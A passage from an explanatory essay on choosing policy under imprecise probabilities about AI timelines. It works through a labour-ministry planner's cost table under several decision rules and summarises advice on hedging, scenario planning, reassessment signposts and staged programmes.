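Readers have to decide how to act on a range. The planner in the labour ministry considers her retraining programme worthwhile only if the probability of fast growth is above 0.7, and after one doubling that probability was between 0.48 and 0.80. Suppose she can wait, run the full programme, or run a half-size version that costs slightly more than half as much because of overheads. The costs below are invented, are in millions of dollars, and include harm to unprepared workers.

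| | Cost under fast growth | Cost otherwise | Expected cost at 0.48 | Expected cost at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 0 | 28.8 | 48.0 |
| Full programme | 30 | 70 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Half-size programme | 47 | 37 | 41.8 | 45.0 |

To minimize expected cost, she needs a single probability. She should run the full programme if she uses 0.80, the top of the range, but wait if she uses the midpoint, 0.64.

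Under the *worst-case rule*, which Sahlin and Weirich defend, she chooses the option whose highest expected cost within the range is lowest. The highest expected costs are 48.0, 50.8 and 45.0, so she picks the half-size programme.

An option is *E-admissible* if it is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. Isaac Levi made this a condition of rational choice. Waiting is best below 0.7 and the full programme is best above it, so both are E-admissible. The half-size programme is never best, so E-admissibility excludes the option that the worst-case rule selects. But it doesn't help her choose between waiting and the full programme.

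The worst-case rule also depends on what she compares the costs with. If she counts savings relative to waiting, waiting always scores 0. The full programme's expected saving runs from −22 to 10, and the half-size programme's from −13 to 3. Waiting now has the best worst case, so she would wait under this rule, although the options and their consequences are the same. The change doesn't affect the other two rules. She can defend the first way of counting if she cares about total harm, but she has to choose it before she applies the rule.

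None of this would matter if the full programme were worthwhile at any probability above 0.4, because every probability in the range would support it over waiting. A practical reason to publish ranges is that they let a reader check whether her decision depends on what the forecaster couldn't settle. A planner who sees only "0.64" can't check this unless the forecaster also publishes a model with settings she can change.

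### Planning for early and late arrival

Wide prediction intervals affect planning even without imprecise probabilities. Ord warns ministers against picking whichever date they like from the credible range, and against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, since it probably won't until the events are about to happen. He recommends hedging against early arrival, when people will be least prepared, by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He thinks most governments hedge too little, but that people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much.

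Plans should also allow for late arrival. Ord notes that by 2035 different companies may lead the field and different politicians will be in power, so policies tailored to today's world may no longer fit. Slow projects such as founding a research field can also be worthwhile. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, it would keep roughly half, though he forecasts a different milestone. A slow project that would otherwise be more than twice as valuable as the best quick one is therefore worth doing on either forecast, if early arrival reduces the value of only the slow one. But Ord adds that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, so this calculation undervalues some quick projects.

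Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to construct scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. They would select scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for. This is useful when probabilities are disputed, but a government can't prepare for everything, and it needs at least rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on each scenario. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that preparing too much for early arrival takes money and attention from other problems. They also want forecasters to estimate how a policy would change the outcome, because a government can't tell from "a 20% chance" whether it can do anything about it.

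They recommend agreeing in advance on signs that would prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take people several weeks without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would call for revising the assumptions behind longer timelines. But they caution against letting such signs trigger a policy automatically, because AI has already passed several remarkable thresholds without much change in policy, and people dispute what each one means when it happens. METR's current tasks are also too short to show when AI can complete projects that take people weeks.

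Sarma and colleagues argue that the timing of a response should depend on the kind of policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, before companies deploy it. Support for workers can respond to observed job losses, but governments should start building the capacity to provide it before the losses appear, because that takes years.

The planner could follow this advice by dividing her programme into stages. Suppose she spends $12 million on capacity now and expands only if she sees signs of fast growth, which would bring the total to $42 million. Her expected cost is then between $26.4 million and $36.0 million, and at every probability in her range it is lower than for the other three options. All three decision rules therefore recommend the staged plan, provided that she recognizes fast growth in time. If she recognizes it too late to expand, she pays the $60 million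 cost of waiting on top of the $12 million she has already spent. The staged plan remains the best option at every probability in the range only if her chance of recognizing fast growth in time is at least about 92%.
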